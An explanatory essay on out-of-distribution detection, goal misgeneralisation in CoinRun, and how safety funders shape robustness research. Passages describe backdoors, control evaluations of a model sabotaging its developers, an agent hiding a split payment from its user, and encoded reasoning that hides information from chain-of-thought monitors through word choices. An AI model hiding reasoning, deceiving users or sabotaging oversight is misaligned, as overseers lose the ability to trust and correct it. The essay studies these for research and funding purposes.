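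According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its baseline was still hard to beat five years later. The benchmark collection *OpenOOD* (2022) included 35 methods. Its successor, by Zhang and colleagues, tested nearly 40 on ImageNet and found that none always performed best.

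Much of the work on such a benchmark is routine data cleanup. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures from one "unfamiliar" collection because they overlapped with CIFAR-10. They also found that some classes in the benchmark's first version were used as example outliers in training and again as outliers in the test, which made the test far too easy. They divide unfamiliar data into "near" sets, which are hard to tell from the familiar data, and "far" sets, which are easier to tell apart from it.

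The table compares some of the 2016 results with those of a recent method from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026).

| Year | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% |
| 2016 | Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% |
| 2016 | Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% |
| 2026 | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 100.00% |
| 2026 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.81% |
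| 2026 | ImageNet | Textures | 96.74% |
| 2026 | ImageNet | NINCO, a hand-picked difficult set | 84.16% |

These rows don't form a trend, because the datasets and models differ. The 2026 method uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of pictures, which may have included many like the "unfamiliar" ones. Only the far sets are close to solved, and some recent gains have also been on those sets. *OODD* (2025) reports 93.64% on the far sets for CIFAR-100, against 82.40% for the next best method.

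### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues at New York University and the bank Capital One criticised the field's main approach. They argue that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns what separates the two and has no reason to learn what an aeroplane looks like. If an aeroplane happens to share a feature that the classifier uses to identify dogs, the classifier may confidently call it a dog.

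A confidence score measures how unsure a model is about which known label fits, not whether any of them fits. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure about them. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated these photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In their tests of 14 models, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

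Other detectors use a network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer, and flag inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To see how well any detector of this kind could do, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never has the unfamiliar images to train on. The classifier still made mistakes on the hardest images, because the network's features did not capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones. This unavoidable error fell slowly as models got larger and was still above 5% in the largest one they tested.

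A detector can instead model the familiar data directly and flag whatever is improbable under that model. Li and colleagues show why this can fail with a one-dimensional example. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The accurate model of the familiar numbers is centred on 0, so it assigns −2 and 2 the same probability, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 86%. A model centred far below 0 assigns lower probability to larger numbers, which is the right order here, and its AUROC is about 92%. The less accurate model can be the better detector because detection also depends on how the unfamiliar data are distributed.

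Some remedies make classifiers worse in other ways. In outlier exposure, developers train the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images. This improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A hospital would probably prefer a model that can read scans from another hospital to one that flags them all as unfamiliar.

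The objection is stronger in principle than in the benchmark results, because detectors do very well on many pairs of datasets. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps, but they argue that detection works when the unfamiliar images happen to differ in ways the network has already learned to detect. There is less reason to expect this when the objects stay the same and only the right goal changes.

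### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun, a simple platform game, has become the standard illustration of goal misgeneralisation. The agent starts at the left, jumps over gaps and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right, and by the end the agent collects it about 95% of the time.

When researchers move the coin, the agent still jumps well and avoids the monsters, but it runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) distinguish this failure from a failure of capability, where an agent does nothing sensible in a new setting. They say earlier work on distribution shift had mostly not made this distinction.

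In every training level, the agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or the right-hand wall, so more levels of the same kind could not have taught it which goal was right. It needed more varied levels. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find the coin anywhere.

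That is an easy fix for a developer who knows in advance what will vary. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that nobody can foresee everything. He imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then encounters a vase. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. The robot has to recognise that it doesn't know and then do something sensible, such as asking a person or keeping still.

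Plaut, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, made a choice much like the funder's. OOD detection had become so popular that he decided he would add little by designing another general-purpose detector. He instead studies why existing detectors succeed or fail where safety is at stake, and how an agent should act once it is uncertain.

### Testing detectors on a wrong goal

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested existing detectors on the game CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right and a second, the "expert", with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever a detector's score crossed its threshold, the expert chose the next move. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none otherwise.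 The researchers compared average reward at each rate of asking for help, because a detector could earn a high reward just by asking constantly.

Five of the scores, including a version of the 2016 confidence score, used the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible moves. Agents using any of these five did better than an agent without help, and the five did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent usually ran past the coin without asking for help and became uncertain only when it reached the wall.

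The team also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns the smallest sphere that fits around its training examples and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. It barely beat the confidence scores on raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels, but did better on the agent's internal features. An agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the confidence scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

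To find out whether better timing was possible, the team trained two helpers on the test levels, which no real user could do in advance. Both did far better than every detector. The helper given the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The helper given only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. The team concluded that the agent's features didn't represent the coin at all. As in the dog-and-cat problem, the agent had never needed to detect the coin to earn its reward.

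Plaut also reports a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and others, in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked. The main methods were:

- MaxProb, which asks when the probability of the agent's favourite move falls below a threshold
- Heuristic, which asks with a fixed probability at every step
- Deep SVDD, on raw images or internal features
- an ensemble, another established OOD method
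- a random baseline, which decides at the start of each level whether to ask

MaxProb and Heuristic did best. Deep SVDD and the ensemble did not beat the random baseline. In Plaut's chart, average returns range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10. Even the agent without help therefore seems to get the coin in about four levels out of five, presumably because it often runs into the coin on the way to the wall. The gap between the lowest and highest returns amounts to roughly one level in seven.

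Heuristic works because an agent in trouble takes more steps and so has more chances to ask. If it asks with a probability of 1% at each step, the chance that it has asked within n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that finds the coin quickly will probably never ask, while one stuck at the wall almost certainly will. The change in the rules may also explain why MaxProb did so much better than the similar scores in the earlier experiment, since a late request is good enough if the expert then takes over and goes back for the coin.

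As Plaut points out, this success depends on the agent losing nothing when it reaches the wall, so that it can safely discover its mistake there. He suggests a version of CoinRun in which the wrong goal kills the agent. Harmful wrong goals are easy enough to produce. For example, DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that kept following a misleading guide even though it could see that it was losing points. In such a setting, a rule that responds only after trouble starts could act too late.

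The evidence against the detectors is also thin. Plaut says all the methods had moderate success at best, and the results he gives come from one game with one kind of shift. He lists the follow-up as under submission and available on request, so outsiders can't easily check it. Still, two rounds of experiments support the same conclusion, and the analysis of the agent's features gives a plausible explanation.

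### What asking for help can guarantee

Plaut and his co-authors have also proved that asking for help can work in theory. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every action, which is unacceptable when a mistake can't be repaired. In Plaut's example, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the choice can't be undone. An agent that learns only by trying actions has to guess, but one that can ask a mentor needs only a single question to learn which action is better.

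The theorem covers an agent that acts for T steps in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Let Q(T) be the number of questions it asks, and let R(T) be its regret, meaning the mentor's expected reward minus its own. Under the assumptions below, there is an algorithm for which

Q(T)/T → 0 and R(T)/T → 0 as T grows.

If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The theorem shows only that the rate falls towards zero. The algorithm mostly learns in an ordinary way and asks when its situation is unlike anything it has met before.

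The main assumption, local generalisation, is that what the agent learns in one situation also applies in similar ones, but less reliably the more they differ. The algorithm must measure this similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and it needs a mentor who can answer. Technical conditions also limit how complicated the learning problem may be.

CoinRun shows that the guarantee depends heavily on what "similar" means. Two screens that differ only in the position of a small coin are nearly identical as images but call for different moves, so the guarantee would need a measure that places them far apart. Plaut says that any suitable description of the situation will do. He leaves open whether standard OOD detectors come close to computing one, but the CoinRun evidence indicates that they don't.

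A further theorem, by Sarah Liaw and Plaut, does without the mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains for a reward of zero. The theorem assumes that rewards can't change suddenly:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where r is the reward for following the policy, d is the distance between two situations and L is a constant. Suppose the reward is 1 in a fully familiar situation and L is 2. At a distance of 0.5 the reward can't be negative, but at a distance of 3 it could be as low as −5. The agent can therefore explore near what it knows and abstain further out. Its average shortfall against the best possible policy again falls towards zero.

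This result also assumes that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is and that situations arrive independently of one another, which rules out cases where one action determines what the agent meets next. Neither algorithm is ready for use in a product, but they give a reason to think that an agent can be cautious without losing much in the long run, provided someone can build a detector for unfamiliar situations.

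Plaut and his colleagues tried a much simpler method for language-model agents. They added a paragraph to the instructions of 12 models, telling them when to quit a task that might do harm, and tested them on 144 simulated tasks. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The study didn't compare this paragraph with a general reminder to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. The study also provides little evidence about wrong goals, and Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models.

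Plaut accepts that an agent with bad goals could pretend to be certain. He wants developers to use his approach during training, so that the agent stays uncertain about its goal and has a reason to ask. He says he doesn't intend it to catch a deceptive agent after release.

### A gap in the field, or a toolbox?

One can read these experiments as showing that academics missed the problem that matters for alignment. The main benchmarks consist of pictures of new things, and a detector can top every ranking without being tested on an agent. Research on agents can miss the goal too. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests detectors on changes in how the simulated world behaves. A standard distance-based detector reaches an AUROC of about 0.9 on some of these changes, so the old tools can work for agents on some kinds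 of shift.

A kinder reading is that the field made an informative test easy to run. Four researchers used a published game and published detectors to find a specific weakness. MaxProb, one of the two best methods in the follow-up, is the 2016 confidence score applied to moves instead of image classes. The score is also useful for language models. Plaut and his colleagues tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions and found that a chat model's highest probability overstates how often it is right, but still helps to predict which answers are right.

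Both readings seem correct to me for different periods, but only the gap matters for the next grant. The tools are already public, and one more image detector would add little to a project like Trinh's. The project lacked an agent that notices things irrelevant to its reward, and the image benchmarks don't test for that. As with adversarial robustness, the field's methods have probably helped alignment more than its benchmark scores have.

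Researchers have started to fill the gap. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built an open benchmark with simulated experts for studying when to ask for help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the misplaced coin without any new information about rewards. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses agents with human-readable decision rules, so that people can see a wrong goal before it does damage. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in small mazes where the goal is an object of a certain colour and shape.

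How a funder counts such projects can change c, the relevant share. Suppose that academics publish 200 papers on OOD detection next year. Four of them study agents with wrong goals and are fully relevant, and 1% of the value of the other 196 carries over. Then

c = (4 + 196 × 1%) / 200 ≈ 3%.

Four papers account for two thirds of that figure. If safety grants paid for them, they should be counted as safety-funded work instead of mainstream work, and c falls to 1%. In the earlier example with equal weights, a c of 3% means that half a million dollars should leave the topic, while a c of 1% means that the topic should gain 1.5 million. These numbers are invented, but the accounting problem is real. Plaut thanks Open Philanthropy for a gift to his centre that supported part of his work, so a funder who counted that work as mainstream would be using research partly paid for by safety money as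 evidence that the topic no longer needs safety money.

A low c is a reason to fund work on the missing variant rather than more image detectors, but only if the funder thinks that variant is important. Someone who shares Critch's low opinion of OOD robustness may not. A good candidate would be the harsher version of CoinRun that Plaut proposes, with a standard score. It might lead academics to study the problem of wrong goals, much as the 2016 baseline led them to study strange images.

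## What safety funders did as robustness research grew

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has a fairly detailed public record of giving universities millions of dollars for research on adversarial robustness. All the grants with known dates came after the field had benchmarks and more than a thousand papers. In 2025 it again invited proposals on attacks and defences, but for language models and under much narrower rules. It doesn't appear to have explained the change publicly.

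### University grants for robustness

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation for one of the smallest gifts, $100,000 to Stanford University for research on machine learning security by Professor Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramer. It considered Tramer a very strong student and expected excellent work in this area to be very important for AI safety. It also hoped more funding would move the field in a direction it liked, and called the gift "a small nudge in that direction".

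This last reason has little to do with neglectedness. A nudge raises c, the relevant share of mainstream work, so it can be worthwhile even in a well-funded field. The crowded topic in the earlier example had $200 million a year of mainstream funding. If a gift raised c from 2.5% to 2.6%, relevant work would grow by $200,000 a year, twice the cost of the Stanford gift. But nobody could detect so small a change in c, which makes the argument very hard to check.

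The other grants have at most a sentence or two of explanation. The table lists 16 university grants for robustness or machine learning security. Most entries come from Open Philanthropy's own pages. Others come from records such as *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. One comes from a third-party database, Longterm Wiki, which lists it as *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*.

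| Date | Researcher and university | Amount | Stated purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2021 | Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Early-career work on adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Aug 2021 | Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | Early-career work on adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation, to improve AI safety | Good Ventures |
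| Aug 2021 | Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | $330,792 | Adversarial robustness | Longterm Wiki |
| Aug 2021 | Aditi Raghunathan, UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Postdoctoral work on adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| About 2021 | Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | $730,000 | Early-career work on adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Jul 2022 | Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Adversarial examples | Open Philanthropy |
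| Aug 2022 | Chaowei Xiao, Arizona State | $200,000 | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |
| Jan 2023 | Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Adversarial robustness; costs of two graduate students | Good Ventures |
| Undated | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramer, Stanford | $100,000 | Machine learning security, as a "small nudge" to the field | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1,430,000 | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
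| Undated | David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | Early-career work on adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | Matthias Bethge, Tübingen | $575,000 | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
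| Undated | Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | $590,000 | Early-career work on robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | Matthias Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 | Adversarial robustness, to improve AI safety | Open Philanthropy |

Some of the grant dates come from indirect evidence. The date of Raghunathan's first grant comes from the page about her second, and the date of the second comes from Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Research on Adversarial Examples* (2026). Schmidt's date is an estimate based on a grant list in which Open Philanthropy placed his award near one from 2021.

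The 16 grants add up to $6,376,648, an incomplete total that is probably too low. It leaves out $1.11 million to Jacob Steinhardt at UC Berkeley in December 2019, because Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* describes that grant as covering robustness, value learning and other subjects. It also leaves out $150,000 for a private institute's security work, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*. If all 16 had run at once for three years, they would have come to about $2 million a year.

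The first dated grant in the table is from January 2021, when robustness was already a busy field. Open Philanthropy must have thought that its money could still achieve something there. The dated grants therefore don't fit the pattern of a safety funder paying for the early work on a problem and leaving once academics take over.

Part of the aim may have been to help early-career researchers. At least six of the grants, making up more than a third of the total, supported early-career or postdoctoral work. None of the grant pages records whether the recipients went on to work on problems closer to alignment.

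The programme may also have depended on a few members of staff. Nine of the records list the people who investigated the grant, and eight of those include Catherine Olsson. If she was the one who knew the field and its researchers, her move to other work could have ended the grants even if nobody had decided that academics were handling the problem adequately.

The latest dated grant is Xie's second, from January 2023. Half of the grants have no date, so the record doesn't show whether or when Open Philanthropy stopped making such grants. Its money also stayed in the field for some time after the awards. In March 2024, 19 months after Xiao's award, $180,707 of his $200,000 was still unspent, and Good Ventures reports that this balance moved with him to the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

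### The 2025 request for proposals

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The $40 million is about six times the total of the grants in the table. Typical grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research organisation.

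The request listed 21 research areas in five groups. The foundation put a star on eight favourites and set a high bar for three others. Adversarial machine learning was the first of the groups, and four of its five areas had stars:

- jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment
- control evaluations, which test whether an untrustworthy model could sabotage its developers without being stopped
- backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model, and other tests of alignment methods
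- alternatives to adversarial training

Open Philanthropy was therefore still interested in worst-case behaviour. How it divided the $40 million among the areas is not public, but an equal split would have given this group about $9.5 million, more than all the traced university grants.

The subject matter had changed, though. None of the 21 areas deals with protecting image classifiers or with OOD detection. Distribution shift comes up mainly as a tool. In the backdoor area, for example, the foundation wanted models that misbehave in a new kind of situation, rather than in response to a particular phrase as in simpler experiments.

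#### Competent violations

A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out the eligibility rules. Proposals on jailbreaks had to look for inputs that make a model competently pursue a goal its developers tried to rule out. Ordinary mistakes, misunderstandings and invented facts did not qualify, because the foundation expected such failures to fade as models became more capable.

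Suppose an agent is told to stay within a travel budget. If it overspends because it misread a price, that is an incompetent failure. But if it overspends, then splits the payment and hides half from its user, it is competently pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The guide says the boundary between the two isn't sharp, and suggests looking for actions that serve the same goal over several steps or when the details of the situation change.

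The rule is based on a judgement about counterfactual impact. Companies already want their products to make fewer mistakes, so a grant aimed at mistakes would mostly bring forward work they would do anyway. This progress comes from companies building better models, not from people working on the problem itself, as happens when a problem is absorbed. A funder could therefore have good reason to drop a type of failure that no academic has ever studied.

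Open Philanthropy offers no data for its expectation that failures from incompetence will fade as AI systems become more capable. The Go experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because KataGo's weakness looks more like incompetence than a wrong goal, and it did not fade when the program became superhuman. The expectation is more convincing for accidental errors than for errors that an attacker provokes.

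The foundation also preferred inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident to inputs designed by an attacker. It described this preference as an interest in safety more than security. One suggested project was to search records of real use for misbehaviour that nobody had tried to cause. The foundation was also more interested in rules that developers train into a model than in rules that a user states in the prompt, which prompt injection research usually tests. A university group with a strong record in attacking chatbots might have had to change its research questions substantially to qualify.

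#### Who the attacker is

Several research areas had their own threat model. For backdoors, the attacker has full control over the model's weights, and studies of weaker attackers were low priority or out of scope. For control evaluations, a red team directs the untrustworthy model and must carry out sabotage before the defenders shut the model down. The foundation favoured cases where ordinary security measures aren't enough and the defenders have to rely on oversight by people or other models.

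Unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, had a particularly demanding test. A red team received the model's weights and some of the facts the developers had tried to remove, and could retrain the model on those facts in any way it liked. If the model then also recovered removed facts that the red team had never seen, the knowledge had still been in the weights.

Rando and colleagues complained that research on attacking language models lacks agreed rules about what an attacker may do. A funder can set such rules for the projects it pays for, which makes their results easier to compare even if the rules aren't the right ones.

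#### The old methods inside new models

The area on alternatives to adversarial training keeps much of the academic field's technique despite the change of subject. In the guide, Open Philanthropy says that adversarial training generalises poorly in language models and damages their other abilities. One replacement it wanted to support is latent adversarial training, which changes the numbers the model computes internally rather than the input.

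These internal numbers, the activations, form a list h. The search looks for a changed list h′ that produces bad behaviour, subject to

‖h′ − h‖ ≤ ε.

This is the same kind of limit as the one on pixel changes, but applied to activations inside the network. The guide points out that inputs that cause rare and extreme behaviour may produce activations far from any in the training data, so a small ε will miss them. But a large ε allows internal states that no real input could produce.

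One suggested project replaces the ball with an ellipsoid that follows the natural spread of the activations. Suppose the activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A ball of radius 5 allows a change of half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. An ellipsoid set at two standard deviations allows a change of 20 in the first and 2 in the second, which fits realistic states better. A researcher with years of experience in image attacks would be well prepared for this project, though a new defence for CIFAR-10 would not have fitted any of the 21 areas.

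#### Where neglect was a stated reason

In one area, the guide gives neglect as a reason for an eligibility rule. Before answering, language models often work through a problem in a text called a chain of thought. People can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but only if it reflects the reasoning that produces the answer.

A model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer in several ways. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may also gain computing time by producing text that stores no information. In encoded reasoning, the model stores information it needs in apparently innocent word choices, such as whether to begin with "Sure" or "Alright". A choice between two words carries one bit, so 20 such choices could distinguish about a million messages.

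Proposals in this area had to study encoded reasoning. Open Philanthropy explained that most research on the subject had neglected it, and that it was riskier and easier to mitigate than the other kinds. These reasons correspond to neglectedness, importance and tractability, but the foundation applied them to one part of a topic and gave no count of papers to support the claim of neglect.

Open Philanthropy took a softer position on interpretability. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to break down a model's internal activity into separate, recognisable features. In the request, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to diversify beyond them because they were the most widely studied approach, but it did not exclude them.

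Applicants also had to show how their project differed from earlier work. The forum announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, listed failing to do this clearly among common faults in proposals. Academic funders ask for novelty too, but Open Philanthropy also required proposals to meet a definition of what matters for safety.

### Did the foundation leave because academics had arrived?

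Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said that universities had taken over the problem of adversarial robustness. Neither the university grant pages nor the 2025 request describes it that way. The reasons Open Philanthropy has stated concern parts of topics, such as encoded reasoning, and problems it expects better models to fix.

Some evidence suggests that crowding affects Coefficient Giving's decisions. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page about placements with the foundation's technical safety team, lists assessing importance, neglectedness and tractability among junior grantmakers' tasks. The grantmakers may also pitch "important neglected work" to possible grantees. The page describes how the team looks for new projects, so it can't show why an earlier programme ended.

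Open Philanthropy's choice of starred topics suggests that relevance mattered more than how crowded a field was. Red-teaming was the second largest topic in Silva's count of safety papers from 2020 to 2025, so a funder that simply avoided crowded fields would probably not have starred jailbreaks. Open Philanthropy did, but its rules excluded most ordinary jailbreak studies. In effect, it treated a less studied part of a popular field as a separate problem.

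Other explanations fit the record just as well. With the rise of language models, the foundation could study systems much closer to the ones it worried about. Its staff may also have changed. According to the request, the areas are "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and are not meant as a ranking of the most important ones. MATS notes that Max Nadeau, one of the team's programme officers, used to research robustness and interpretability. Those two subjects account for 12 of the 21 areas.

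The results of the request would be better evidence than its wording, but few are easy to trace. Good Ventures records one grant from it, $1.1 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, for work with outside researchers, but doesn't specify which research areas they chose. The technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS, so the university robustness programme was small by comparison. Moving all of it elsewhere would have barely changed the foundation's overall spending.

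### Where other funders put robustness

The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences also kept robustness in its plans but restricted the kind it would support. Its 2026 funding call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, covers failures of robustness under distribution shift, among other topics. It excludes the discovery of jailbreaks and other improvised attacks unless the work is connected to the "fundamental science of robustness". It also excludes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Grants can reach $5 million over up to three years.

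Much like Open Philanthropy's backdoor area, the agenda uses distribution shift to reveal what a system is really aiming at. It defines a system's goal as what the system reliably steers towards in different contexts, including under pressure or distribution shift. Its questions include when models learn goals that fit their training but lead them astray elsewhere, and what distinguishes this from confusion or simple error. This failure is goal misgeneralisation, the variant that image benchmarks don't cover. OOD detection is not among the agenda's questions.

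The two funders set different conditions for funding jailbreak research. An applicant to Open Philanthropy had to show that the model pursued a bad goal competently, while an applicant to Schmidt Sciences has to explain what the attack teaches about robustness in general. A study could easily meet one condition and not the other. Schmidt Sciences has already funded "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses", a project in an area of security that Open Philanthropy gave lower priority.

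Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that leading AI companies do most safety research on the largest models and that academics are "underleveraged". Companies have less commercial reason to fund basic safety science than better products, so Schmidt Sciences sees a role for philanthropy in funding universities to do the work. On this view, a topic can be popular in universities and still lack academic research on the most important systems.

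Governments and philanthropists also fund some of this research together. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project with partners that include companies, philanthropic funds and an Australian government department. The project has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and UK AISI has announced 60 grantees.

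The project's stated subject is alignment, so robustness proposals have to compete with other alignment work for a place in it. The large number of applications suggests that many researchers will propose alignment work if funding is offered. The mix of funders also makes it harder to separate safety-motivated money from mainstream money, so a foundation that contributes has to subtract its own share before estimating c.

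Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, reports that DARPA (the US defence research agency) and the US National Science Foundation announced a university forum in June 2026. It covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness for national security, and its projects are to cost between $750,000 and $3 million. The agencies were still asking universities for information at the time, so the plans may have changed since.

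If the programme goes ahead as Griffin describes, it would give university labs another source of robustness funding should safety donors leave. A few projects of this size could equal Open Philanthropy's total traced spending on robustness. But a defence agency mainly needs systems that withstand an enemy's attacks, and under its 2025 rules Open Philanthropy gave that kind of work lower priority than work on misbehaviour that arises without an attacker.

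## What leaving costs, and how to leave in part

The earlier calculations assumed that a funder can move a dollar from one topic to another without losing any of its value. That is roughly true of a grant budget, but much less true of the people it has been paying.

When a three-year grant ends, a foundation can give the next one to somebody else. But a professor who has spent ten years attacking image classifiers has skills, students and a reputation that are worth most in that subject. If the foundation stops funding her, she will probably keep working on it and look for another sponsor, and the foundation will have to find other people for the new topic.

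How much this matters depends on whether money or people are scarcer. EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations. If it is right, a neglected topic would gain more from ten experienced researchers than from the few million dollars that had supported them.

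Switching costs can decide a close case, but they are a weak reason to stay when c is high. At c = 5%, the best move from topic A to topic B was worth only about $0.4 million a year. If the move wastes $1 million once, because labs abandon half-finished projects and new grantees need time to learn the subject, the funder needs two and a half years to recover the loss. At c = 20%, leaving completely was worth $3.3 million a year, so the funder would recover even a $4 million loss in little more than a year.

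### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

The best evidence on moving researchers comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change their subject. The NIH mostly funds scientists' own ideas, but it also runs competitions on narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each. Myers measured how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. If scientists pass up money for a topic slightly outside their own, their choices give an idea of how much money it would take to make them switch.

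Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, puts the price of a 30% change at about $4 million. Changes of that size are common in his data, but all of the NIH's usual types of grant are much smaller than $4 million. In an earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the price of a one-standard-deviation change, which he considered small, at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

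When scientists decided whether to apply for funding, fit with their earlier work mattered far more than the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to earlier work had about 100 times the effect on that decision of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also checked whether winning changed what scientists did. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

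The $4 million pays for research in the new direction, so it isn't simply a loss. According to the 2020 paper, targeted competitions also seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

At this price, the $6.4 million in Open Philanthropy's 16 traced university grants would have paid for fewer than two changes of 30%. Most recipients were therefore probably doing robustness research they already wanted to do. Ending such grants won't push them into a neglected topic, and another grant of the usual size, around $330,000, may not be enough to attract them to one.

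The NIH price is probably an overestimate for machine learning, though. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and permits, while a robustness researcher who turns to reward models can keep the same computers and much of the same mathematics. Research on attacks and defences moved to language models within a few years, although new students must have done some of that work. Competition from AI companies pushes the price up, since a foundation may have to match what they offer.

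Myers knew of no grant whose only purpose was to let scientists change their lab's focus. A safety funder could offer one, for example by paying a professor who works on robustness to spend a year learning a new subject, without expecting any papers. The funder would risk paying for the year only to have the professor return to working on image classifiers.

### Students, grantees and applicants

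A doctorate often takes about five years, longer than most grants last. If a funder leaves in a student's third year, the supervisor has to find other money or the student has to change projects. A robustness lab can usually turn to mainstream sponsors, so the student will probably finish, but perhaps with a thesis that no longer addresses the safety version of the problem. Students working on a neglected version are at greater risk of losing their projects, because there may be no other sponsor.

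Protecting students is fairly cheap. Cihang Xie's second grant from Open Philanthropy contributed $57,000 for each of two graduate students. At that rate, a foundation could help twenty students finish for about $1.1 million.

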